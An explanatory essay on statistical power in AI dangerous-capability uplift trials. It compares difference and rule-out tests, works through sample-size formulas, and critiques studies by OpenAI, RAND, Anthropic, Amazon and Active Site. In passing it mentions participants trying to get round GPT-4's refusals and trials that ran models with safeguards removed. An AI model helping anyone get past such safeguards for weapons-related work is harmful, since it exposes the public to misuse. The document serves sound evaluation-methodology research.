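# Who should bear the burden of statistical power in dangerous-capability testing

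## What is the burden of statistical power?

Dangerous-capability testing checks, usually before release, whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by guiding them through producing a virus or attacking a computer network. The companies that develop the models do much of this testing, and government institutes and independent research groups do some. Many of the tests only put questions to the model. They show what the model can answer, but not whether a person with the model could do more than the same person with a search engine and a textbook.

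Researchers call that extra ability uplift. It is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with an AI model than with the resources they would have without it. An uplift study measures this directly, usually through a randomised controlled trial, the design used to test drugs. Most human studies of misuse have been in biology, and many are small enough that they can easily miss a real effect. When such a study finds no effect, whoever has to decide about the model can't tell whether there was none or the study missed it. Somebody has to bear the risk of that uncertainty, and reducing it requires somebody to pay for a larger study.

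### How an uplift study works

In the usual design, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, or arms. The AI arm gets the model and the internet, and the control arm gets the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the share of each arm that completes it. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill and motivation, so a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials with at least two arms. The median study had 110 participants, or 55 per arm if split evenly between two arms.

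Any uplift figure is relative to what the control arm had access to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists ways this comparison can go wrong. Researchers have considerable freedom in designing the control arm, and participants may break its rules, for instance by using a commercial chatbot after hours. If they do, the arms become more alike and the model looks less useful than it is.

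Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. A rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% is a difference of five percentage points and a ratio of 2. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it has no units and can be compared across tasks with different scoring. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a flag that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether. The flag is weak evidence unless the control arm is large. When 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control arm of 20 people will contain no successes about a third of the time.

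Researchers use statistical tests to account for luck of this kind. A test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers hold provisionally and reject only if data like theirs would be improbable if the claim were true. In most trials, the null hypothesis is that the treatment makes no difference. By convention, "improbable" means a chance of 5% or less, and a result that meets this threshold is called "statistically significant". A one-sided test checks for an effect in one direction, here an increase in success, while a two-sided test checks for an effect in either direction.

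A false positive is finding uplift where there is none, and a false negative is missing uplift that exists. Besides stating whether they found uplift, researchers normally report a confidence interval, a range of effects around their estimate. If they repeated the study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. A wide interval means that the results are compatible with effects of very different sizes.

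Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A study with 90% power to detect a doubling will miss a true doubling one time in ten. Power depends on the effect size, so the same study may be almost certain to detect a tenfold rise but likely to miss a doubling. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a stated chance (usually 80% or 90%) of detecting. Power rises with the number of participants. It falls when the effect is small, when success is rare, or when researchers require a lower false positive rate.

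### Three burdens

Someone who says that AI developers should "bear the burden" of showing their models to be safe may mean any of three things.

The burden of production is the duty to run the study or pay for it. The burden of persuasion falls on the party that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Both terms come from the law of evidence. For an AI model, the result of losing depends on the default, which is what happens to the model while the question is unsettled. If the default is release, those who want restrictions bear the burden of persuasion. If the default is restriction, or release only with added safeguards such as classifiers and access controls, the developer bears it.

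Another burden is choosing the margin and the error rates. The margin is the smallest uplift that would matter for a decision, and researchers should fix it before the study. The error rates are how often the study is allowed to be wrong in each direction. "Burden" is a slightly odd word for this task, since most parties would be glad to have it, but these choices determine how large an adequate study must be and therefore how heavy the other burdens are.

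These burdens can fall on different parties. *Precaution*, a text by the American advocacy group Beyond Pesticides, gives an example from pesticide registration. Manufacturers run or commission the toxicity tests, so they carry the burden of production. On this account, the Environmental Protection Agency in practice registers a product unless somebody demonstrates unreasonable harm, so the agency carries the burden of persuasion. The tests need no minimum power, so nobody has to ensure that they could find the harm they are meant to detect. In AI studies, too, a party can provide money without having control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The funders had a say in the trial's design but no authority over it.

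If a law made developers pay for uplift studies but kept release as the default and let them choose the sample size, they could pay for a study too small to detect uplift and still release the model.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety

Medicine has long misread inconclusive trials. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when its result was not significant. The word suggests that the trial has shown the treatments to be equal, when usually it has only failed to show that they differ. In a late-1970s review they cited, only 30% of 71 trials with non-significant results had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

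Altman and Bland's worst example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding varicose veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the chance of a false positive when there is no difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also pointed to 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five had significant results on their own, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

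They also argued that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but that with a possible public health hazard, one has to ask whether missing evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing. This distinction bears on the burden of persuasion because the same non-significant result that keeps a drug off the market leaves a suspected hazard in place.

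Null results still have some value. How much one should move a reader's opinion depends on how probable the result is if the model is dangerous, compared with how probable it is if the model is harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this comparison for tests that give a model a fixed set of prompts and count harmful answers. Suppose that 520 prompts produce none. That result is about 14 times less probable if the true rate of harmful answers is 1% than if it is 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is 0.77 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it should hardly shift an opinion about which of those two rates is correct. For a study of fixed size, the rarer the harm, the weaker the evidence from a null result. Uplift studies of difficult tasks have the same problem, since few people in either arm succeed.

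### The difference test and the rule-out test

Nearly all of this trouble comes from using a test designed for one question to answer another. The usual test, here called a difference test, takes "no uplift" as its null hypothesis. The alternative is that people with the model succeed more often. If the data do not contradict the null hypothesis, it is retained, however few people took part.

Write *c* for the success rate in the control arm, *t* for the true rate in the AI arm and *m* for the average of the two. The number of people per arm that a difference test needs is then approximately

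n = [zα · √(2m(1 − m)) + zβ · √(c(1 − c) + t(1 − t))]² ÷ (t − c)²

zα and zβ are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the error rates. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, zα is 1.645, and for 90% power, zβ is 1.28. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculation, gives the two-sided version of the same formula. The important term is the squared difference in the denominator, because it means that halving the effect one wants to find roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

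A rule-out test reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that uplift is at least as large as the margin, and evaluators check whether the data contradict it. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. For an AI model, the aim is to show that it is not unacceptably more helpful than the internet. A difference test finds uplift when the lower end of the confidence interval is above a ratio of 1, whereas a rule-out test succeeds when the upper end is below the margin.

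The usual formula for a rule-out test on the ratio scale works with logarithms, because estimated ratios are lopsided (they cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit) and logarithms make them roughly symmetrical. With *M* for the margin,

n = (zα + zβ)² × [(1 − c)/c + (1 − t)/t] ÷ [ln M − ln(t/c)]²

If the model gives no uplift, *t* equals *c*, and the expression shrinks to (zα + zβ)² × 2(1 − c)/c ÷ (ln M)².

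Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, stress that the effect size planners choose for a difference test helps set the sample size but is not used in the analysis, whereas in a rule-out test it is the margin against which the result is judged. A wider margin therefore makes a rule-out test easier to pass. They add that investigators sometimes work out how many patients they can afford and justify a margin afterwards.

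The two tests are compatible, and one interval can serve for both. If the interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 1.6 and the margin is 2, the study has shown that the model helps people, but by less than the margin.

The rule-out form also suits claims about the model alone. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ask when an evaluator may conclude that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold. For a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, the evaluator needs 299 independent attempts with no successes. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the power to support the accompanying policy claims. They also offer a procedure that checks results as they arrive and stops early, which can need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

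Careless work makes a rule-out test easier to pass, a weakness that difference tests mostly lack. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial run so badly that both arms receive the same mixture of treatments. The arms will look alike, and the trial will probably "show" non-inferiority. The same thing happens in an uplift study if the control arm secretly uses AI or the AI arm barely uses the model. So a developer who passes a rule-out test still has to show that the study could have found uplift if there had been any. Drug trials sometimes add a placebo arm for this purpose. An uplift study might add an arm with help that almost certainly works, such as an expert tutor.

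### One study under both tests

Suppose 5% of people in the control arm can complete a task, researchers use a one-sided error rate of 5%, and each arm has 75 people. The trial by Hong and colleagues was similar, with 76 and 77 people in its arms and a control success rate of 6.6%.

Suppose also that the model doubles the success rate, to 10%. On average, about four people in the control arm and seven or eight in the AI arm will succeed. A difference test has about a 31% chance of finding a significant effect. At 90% power, its minimum detectable effect is a rise from 5% to about 21%, or roughly fourfold.

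A non-significant result from this study is therefore not very informative. It happens 95% of the time if the model gives no uplift and 69% of the time if the model doubles success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to 42%. The same result from a study with 90% power would lower it to about 10%.

If both arms have a 5% success rate, the estimated ratio is 1 and the upper confidence limit is about 3.2. The study can exclude uplift above roughly threefold but nothing smaller, so a doubling or even a tripling remains compatible with the data. It would still be natural and accurate to say that the study found no effect.

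Better answers need many more people, as the formulas show for the same 5% control rate and one-sided error rate, with 90% power throughout.

| Aim of the study | True effect of the model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a doubling | Doubling | about 470 |
| Exclude a doubling | No uplift | about 680 |
| Exclude a doubling | 1.3-fold uplift | about 1,500 |
| Exclude a 1.3-fold rise | No uplift | about 4,700 |
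| Exclude a rise of five percentage points | No uplift | about 330 |

All of these figures are approximations. They assume arms of equal size, participants who work independently, no dropouts and a control arm that follows the rules. A study that breaks any of these assumptions needs more people. The figures also rely on the normal curve, which is accurate for large studies but rough for 75 people per arm with only a handful of successes. At that size, an exact test for small counts would miss the doubling somewhat more often than two times in three. For larger studies, the formulas agree with published examples. The difference-test formula comes within one or two people of the 433 per arm that *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* reports for rates of 5% and 10%, at 80% power and a two-sided error rate of 5%.

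Excluding a doubling would make the burden of production much heavier. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered each of its 153 participants 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or about 24,000 hours in total. A trial with 680 people per arm, enough to exclude a doubling, would take about 212,000 hours on the same schedule.

Excluding uplift does not always take more people than detecting it. In the last row of the table, excluding a rise of five percentage points takes fewer people than detecting a doubling. Both concern the step from 5% to 10%, but the scale of the margin differs. Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, warn that investigators sometimes ignore the choice of scale despite its large effect on sample size. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* uses a stricter one-sided error rate of 2.5%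 and gives 832 people per arm for excluding a doubling from 5% and 400 for excluding a rise of five points. The scale also changes what the standard means when the control rate differs from what the planners expected. If only 3% of the control arm succeed, a margin of a doubling puts the limit at 6%, and a margin of five percentage points puts it at 8%.

The required sample size depends heavily on the control rate. Excluding a doubling takes about 140 participants per arm when 20% of people succeed unaided, and about 3,500 when 1% do. Researchers can use fewer participants if they choose an easier task, but the results may be less informative about the dangerous one.

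The choice of margin and error rates can greatly change how large a study must be. A demand for high power does little to determine that size until someone has chosen the margin. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They ask for 95% power at a 5% error rate against the smallest uplift of safety concern. They also ask for equivalence tests, which check that an effect lies inside bounds fixed in advance, in place of claims of "no significant difference". They mention a fivefold rise as an example of an uplift of concern. With that margin, a one-sided difference test in the example with a 5% baseline meets their power standard with about 70 people per arm, so the study that misses most doublings would pass. If the smallest uplift of concern is a doubling, the same standard requires about 600 per arm.

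By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, on the ground that early false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. If the threshold is one-sided, the 75-per-arm study's chance of detecting a doubling would fall from 31% to about 8%, and reaching 90% power would take about 820 people per arm. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI trials, including productivity studies, where a strict threshold guards against hype. In a difference test for misuse, the same threshold protects the developer from a false alarm but leaves the public more exposed to a missed danger unless the study is enlarged to compensate. The guidelines also ask researchers to calculate power and state whether a trial tests for superiority or non-inferiority, and they suggest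 equivalence tests where researchers expect little or no effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on volunteers who were taken through a draft laboratory protocol. It concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how people use the model. Such a description can reveal things that a success rate hides, such as volunteers finding the AI's questions distracting, and could well improve the next study. But a decision about release needs some estimate of how much more often people succeed with the model, and an account of a few volunteers cannot bound that number. A description also doesn't settle which party should lose when the number stays uncertain.

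Who bears the burden depends on the test. Under a difference test with 75 participants per arm, a developer whose model doubles the success rate will get no significant finding two times in three, and that chance approaches 95% as the study gets smaller. Under a rule-out test with a margin of 2, a developer whose model gives no uplift will fail to exclude a doubling about three times in four. A small study therefore favours the developer if a significant finding of uplift triggers restrictions. If the developer must instead exclude the margin before release, a small study counts against it and gives it a reason to pay for a larger one.

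## What have AI uplift studies been able to rule out?

Published uplift studies have ruled out very large effects but not moderate ones. The tightest limit for hands-on laboratory work comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which excluded more than a 2.6-fold rise in novices' success but not a doubling. Most of the other studies that found no significant uplift were smaller and seldom had a preset margin, so it is hard to say what their null results exclude. On computer-based tasks, researchers have found uplift of more than a doubling.

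### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The 2024 studies tested models that are now long out of date, but the argument over how to read their results still applies. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what was then the largest human study of AI and biological threats. The company ran it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent time trying to get round its refusals.

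Participants worked on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average for accuracy, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the average gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant in OpenAI's analysis, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

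That conclusion depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the arms, covering five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If a model is useless, 50 independent tests with a 5% false positive rate will produce at least one significant result 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state how many tests it counted, but if it counted all 50, each difference had to meet a threshold of 0.1% instead of 5%.

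The correction costs power. For average scores, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is approximately

d = (zα + zβ) · √(2/n)

where *n* is the number of people per arm and *d* is the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided threshold of 5% and 80% power, *d* is about 0.7. A gap of that size would put the average person with the model above roughly three-quarters of the control arm. At a threshold of 0.1%, *d* rises to about 1.1, which would put the average person with the model above 86% of the control arm. A true gap of 0.7 standard deviations, which the uncorrected test would find four times in five, would reach significance only about one time in four.

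Restoring the lost power would have taken about 63 people per arm. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It gave three reasons for not recruiting more people, which were cost, time and, peculiar to this field, the fact that every extra participant learns something about how to make a biological threat.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus based his critique on this footnote, arguing that the Bonferroni correction suits studies that make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He said OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and a single test of it needed no correction. He thought the company had underreported a significant result, probably by accident.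 He also argued that arms of 25 were too small and that nobody can prove a null hypothesis.

Marcus was right on the main point. Whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate is one question, and splitting it across 50 tests made a positive result much harder to get. But a single test protects against false positives only if researchers choose it before they see the data, and Marcus asked for a preregistered test in any follow-up.

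His supporting calculations are weaker. He noted that more experts reached a high score with the model than without it on all five tasks, which would happen by luck once in 32 times if the tasks were independent coin tosses. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with the model reached the high score on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it. Chance alone would divide those five successes at least this favourably to the model about 17% of the time. Formulation among experts was also one of ten combinations of task and group that he could have picked.

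The data do limit how large the effect is likely to be. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the matching 90% confidence interval lies above zero. Such an interval is symmetrical around the gain, so GPT-4 probably raised experts' average accuracy by between zero and about 1.8 points out of 10. Whether 1.8 points still counts as "mild" depends on the margin, and OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know what increase would be dangerous.

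OpenAI also said that most statistical methods are designed to limit false positives, whereas false negatives may do far more harm in evaluations of model risk. Its own correction had made false negatives more likely.

### Other studies that graded written plans

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study around the same time as OpenAI's. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. OpenAI understood RAND to have concluded that language models did not increase access to information at that time. That conclusion is too firm for a study of fifteen teams, which would often fail to detect even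 a large improvement.

Anthropic has run several trials. In 2024, one with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A later trial of the Claude 4 models had a more worrying result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, describes the later trial's design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

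Scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of average scores, so they do not mean that 2.53 times as many people could have acquired a weapon. With groups this small, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the two models reports that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards. The inconclusive evidence counted against Anthropic under a policy that the company had written itself.

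Anthropic has since found further gains in trials with experts. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 1.97-fold uplift for biologists with PhDs on a virus reconstruction task. In 2026, it found in a trial for Claude Mythos Preview that experts with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for experts with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. In these two trials, as in OpenAI's, the people who gained from the model already had advanced training, and trials with novices do not put a limit on uplift for such people.

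*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the study with the most participants. Researchers from Amazon and a partner firm, Nemesys Insights, tested an Amazon model before its release by recruiting 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants wrote a plan with the internet alone. Others had the model from the start, and a crossover group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

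The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality improved both when people wrote with the model from scratch and when they used it to revise. Both improvements had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four kinds.

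Every added condition makes a finding of material uplift less likely, even when the uplift is real. Two independent tests that each have 80% power will both detect a real effect only 64% of the time. Amazon's two comparisons share some of their plans, so that figure does not apply exactly, but requiring both can only reduce power. The researchers give no power calculation. They did fix a margin in advance (10% of the scale), which few uplift studies have done, but they used it to make uplift harder to establish. With this many participants, they could also have tested, for each kind of weapon, whether the data excluded an improvement of 10%.

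Amazon then added safeguards against radiological misuse and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The more statistical power the second test had, the more reassuring this result is, because a model can fall short of a demanding standard and still give people considerable help.

The table gives roughly the smallest gap that each study of written plans could detect with 80% power, before correction for multiple comparisons. It assumes arms of equal size where the split is not known, and it makes the smallest studies look slightly more sensitive than they were.

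| Study | Sample | Result | Detectable gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts in three arms | No significant uplift | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 25 per arm, in two groups | Gains, not significant after correction | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4, 2025 | 8–10 per arm | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high | 1.1–1.2 |
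| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 35–49 with the model and 85–92 without, per kind of weapon | Material uplift for radiological plans only | 0.45–0.5 |

The newest trial, a small one with novices, instead compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) found no statistically significant difference between them. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Comparing a new model with one that people can already download makes sense if the question is what the new model's release adds. Benchmarks support the result, since Beam correctly answered 61% of a set of questions on dangerous human pathogens and Kimi K3 answered 60%.

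But small increases can compound. If five successive models each raised success 1.3-fold over the one before, the last would give 3.7 times the original rate. Ruling out any one of those increases would take a trial with thousands of people, so a series of small trials could find no significant difference at any release.

### The laboratory trial

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and a grader's opinion of a plan is an uncertain guide to whether it would work, so Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested people doing laboratory work. The trial, by Hong and colleagues, ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for it.

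The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI arm could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control arm could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

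The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people in the AI arm managed this (5.2%), against five of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm, a difference large enough that 75 people per arm give 90% power. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than either group had expected, so the trial had far less power than planned. Using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so these ratios correspond to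 success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm.

The trial's minimum detectable effect at 90% power was a rise from 6.6% to about 23%, or 3.5-fold, so as a difference test it provides little evidence about a doubling.

The interval is more informative as a rule-out test. The trial passes with a margin of 3, because the interval's upper limit is 2.62, but fails with a margin of 2. It would still fail at the looser one-sided error rate of 5%, which lowers the upper limit to about 2.2 or 2.3. If the models gave no uplift, the trial would have needed about 500 people per arm to exclude a doubling with 90% power at this success rate.

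The result looks more favourable in percentage points. The upper limit for the difference between the arms is six or seven points, so the trial excludes by a wide margin both the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for and the 15 points the forecasters had expected. But expressed as ratios, both expectations were a little over 2, which the trial does not exclude. The result can reassure someone who fears that AI will let a large share of novices produce viruses, but not someone who fears that it will double the small number of people who can.

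A result based on nine successes is also fragile. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the upper limit for the ratio would have risen from 2.6 to about 3.5.

Because so few people completed the whole workflow, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in this range.) The upper limit is the same as the main result's only by coincidence. The main result is about completing the three core tasks and comes from a test that the researchers registered beforehand. The pooled estimate is about success on a single new task, and they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The pooled analysis gives a probability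 of about 86% that AI improves success, but neither result rules out a doubling.

Some of the other outcomes favoured the models more clearly. In the AI arm, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the control arm (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across the individual tasks, because they judged that each measured a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. OpenAI had corrected for multiple comparisons. The cell growth results at least suggest that the trial could detect help from a model.

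They also make it less likely that the arms had similar results only because people in the control arm cheated by using AI tools. Only four people in that arm reported doing so, and excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Weak use of the models is a more serious concern. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs of cells or equipment might have helped with troubleshooting. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than these participants did.

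### What the trial cost and why novices failed

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote about it for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. He put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. For comparison, he estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions for AI models, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million.

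At the same cost per participant, a trial with 500 people per arm would cost about $12.5 million. That estimate is probably too high, because Righetti reports that most of the costs are fixed. He regards the need for skilled staff as the main obstacle. The completed trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He would like to see such trials run regularly, alongside the quicker tests that developers run for each release.

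Righetti considers the result very informative despite the trial's low power, because it surprised most of the experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. Lowering an estimate is reasonable for people who had expected an effect of 15 or 20 percentage points, but those who had expected a doubling from a low base have less reason to do so. He also stresses that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice doing bench work with AI. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams to design new weapons would be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

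*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026) gives a further reason for caution. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before starting work at the bench. Choosing fragments requires no manual skill, so a language model ought to be able to help.

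Lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures in the AI arm than the original data suggested. Of the 60 people in that arm who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. Participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable assembly method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

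If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues note that those who chose badly might have failed later anyway. Still, wrong advice from the models seems to have caused many of the failures. The team found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handled poorly written questions better.

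Many novices failed because the models gave bad advice, so the trial's 2.6-fold limit on uplift applies to mid-2025 models and may be too low for current ones. If novices had failed only because they lacked practical skill, the limit might hold for later models too.

### Larger uplift on computer-based tasks

A smaller study, of work done entirely on computers, found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They describe people with access to language models as 4.16 times more accurate than people with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

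That figure is an odds ratio, so "times more accurate" overstates the uplift somewhat. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. Even the lower limit of 2.63 corresponds to a rise from 5% to about 12%, which is more than a doubling. The study therefore easily passes a difference test, but a developer who had to rule out a doubling on these tasks would fail.

Fifty-seven people were enough partly because the effect was large and partly because many of them answered several questions, which gives more data per person than a single success or failure after eight weeks. But the design has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they alternated between having and not having the models instead of switching in a random order. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, mostly one each. Everyone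 knew whether they had a model, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

The uplift also varied widely between tasks. On a test of practical virology, average scores were 0.277 with the models and 0.051 without. On a virology design task for which the researchers had supplied the key scientific paper, the group with models scored slightly lower, at 0.534 against 0.582. The paper may have provided much of the help that participants would otherwise have gotten from the models.

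These results are compatible with those from the laboratory, because answering questions and handling cells are different skills. But they narrow the possible explanations for the laboratory result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, which was to design DNA fragments on a computer, people with models scored 0.778 and people without them scored 0.167. The laboratory participants, most of whom could not be expected to program, often chose the wrong fragments even with models of the same generation. People's existing skills seem to affect how much they get out of a model.

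### How null results become claims of safety

Very small trials can hardly produce a positive finding. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study with volunteers, compared five people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with five who had the internet alone, and it states that it lacked statistical power. With five people per arm, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant. An Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants, also from 2025, found no evidence of uplift, but it has the same limitation.

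Summaries by others tend to omit such caveats. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the early controlled studies as having found "limited evidence" that general-purpose models substantially increased dangerous capabilities. The phrase is accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean that the studies found limited uplift. With 15 teams or 25 people per arm, the evidence would have been limited even if the uplift had been considerable.

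Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found the same problem in tests of models without human participants. They audited published evaluations against the safety threshold implied by each evaluation's own policy claim, and several fell short.

They also show how to correct for testing several capabilities at once, with methods that include the Bonferroni correction. The correction made uplift harder to report in OpenAI's study, but in a rule-out test it makes safety harder to claim. For a threshold of 1% and an overall error rate of 5%, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success to make the claim about one capability, and 528 for each capability to make it about ten together.

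## Do developers gain from running small studies?

Developers gain from small studies if an inconclusive result lets them release the model. If an inconclusive result blocks release, a developer with a harmless model does better with a large study, but one that knows its model is dangerous still prefers the smallest study the rules allow. These incentives follow from the arithmetic of the tests, but there is much less evidence about whether AI developers act on them.

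### How the default changes the best sample size

In the earlier example, 5% of people succeed unaided and the one-sided error rate is 5%. Suppose the developer wants to release its model without extra safeguards. Under a release default, it may do so unless a difference test finds uplift. A restriction default requires it to first exclude a doubling of the success rate with a rule-out test. The table gives the developer's approximate chance of an unrestricted release.

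| People per arm | Release default, no uplift | Release default, doubling | Restriction default, no uplift | Restriction default, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 84% | 14% | 5% |
| 75 | 95% | 69% | 25% | 5% |
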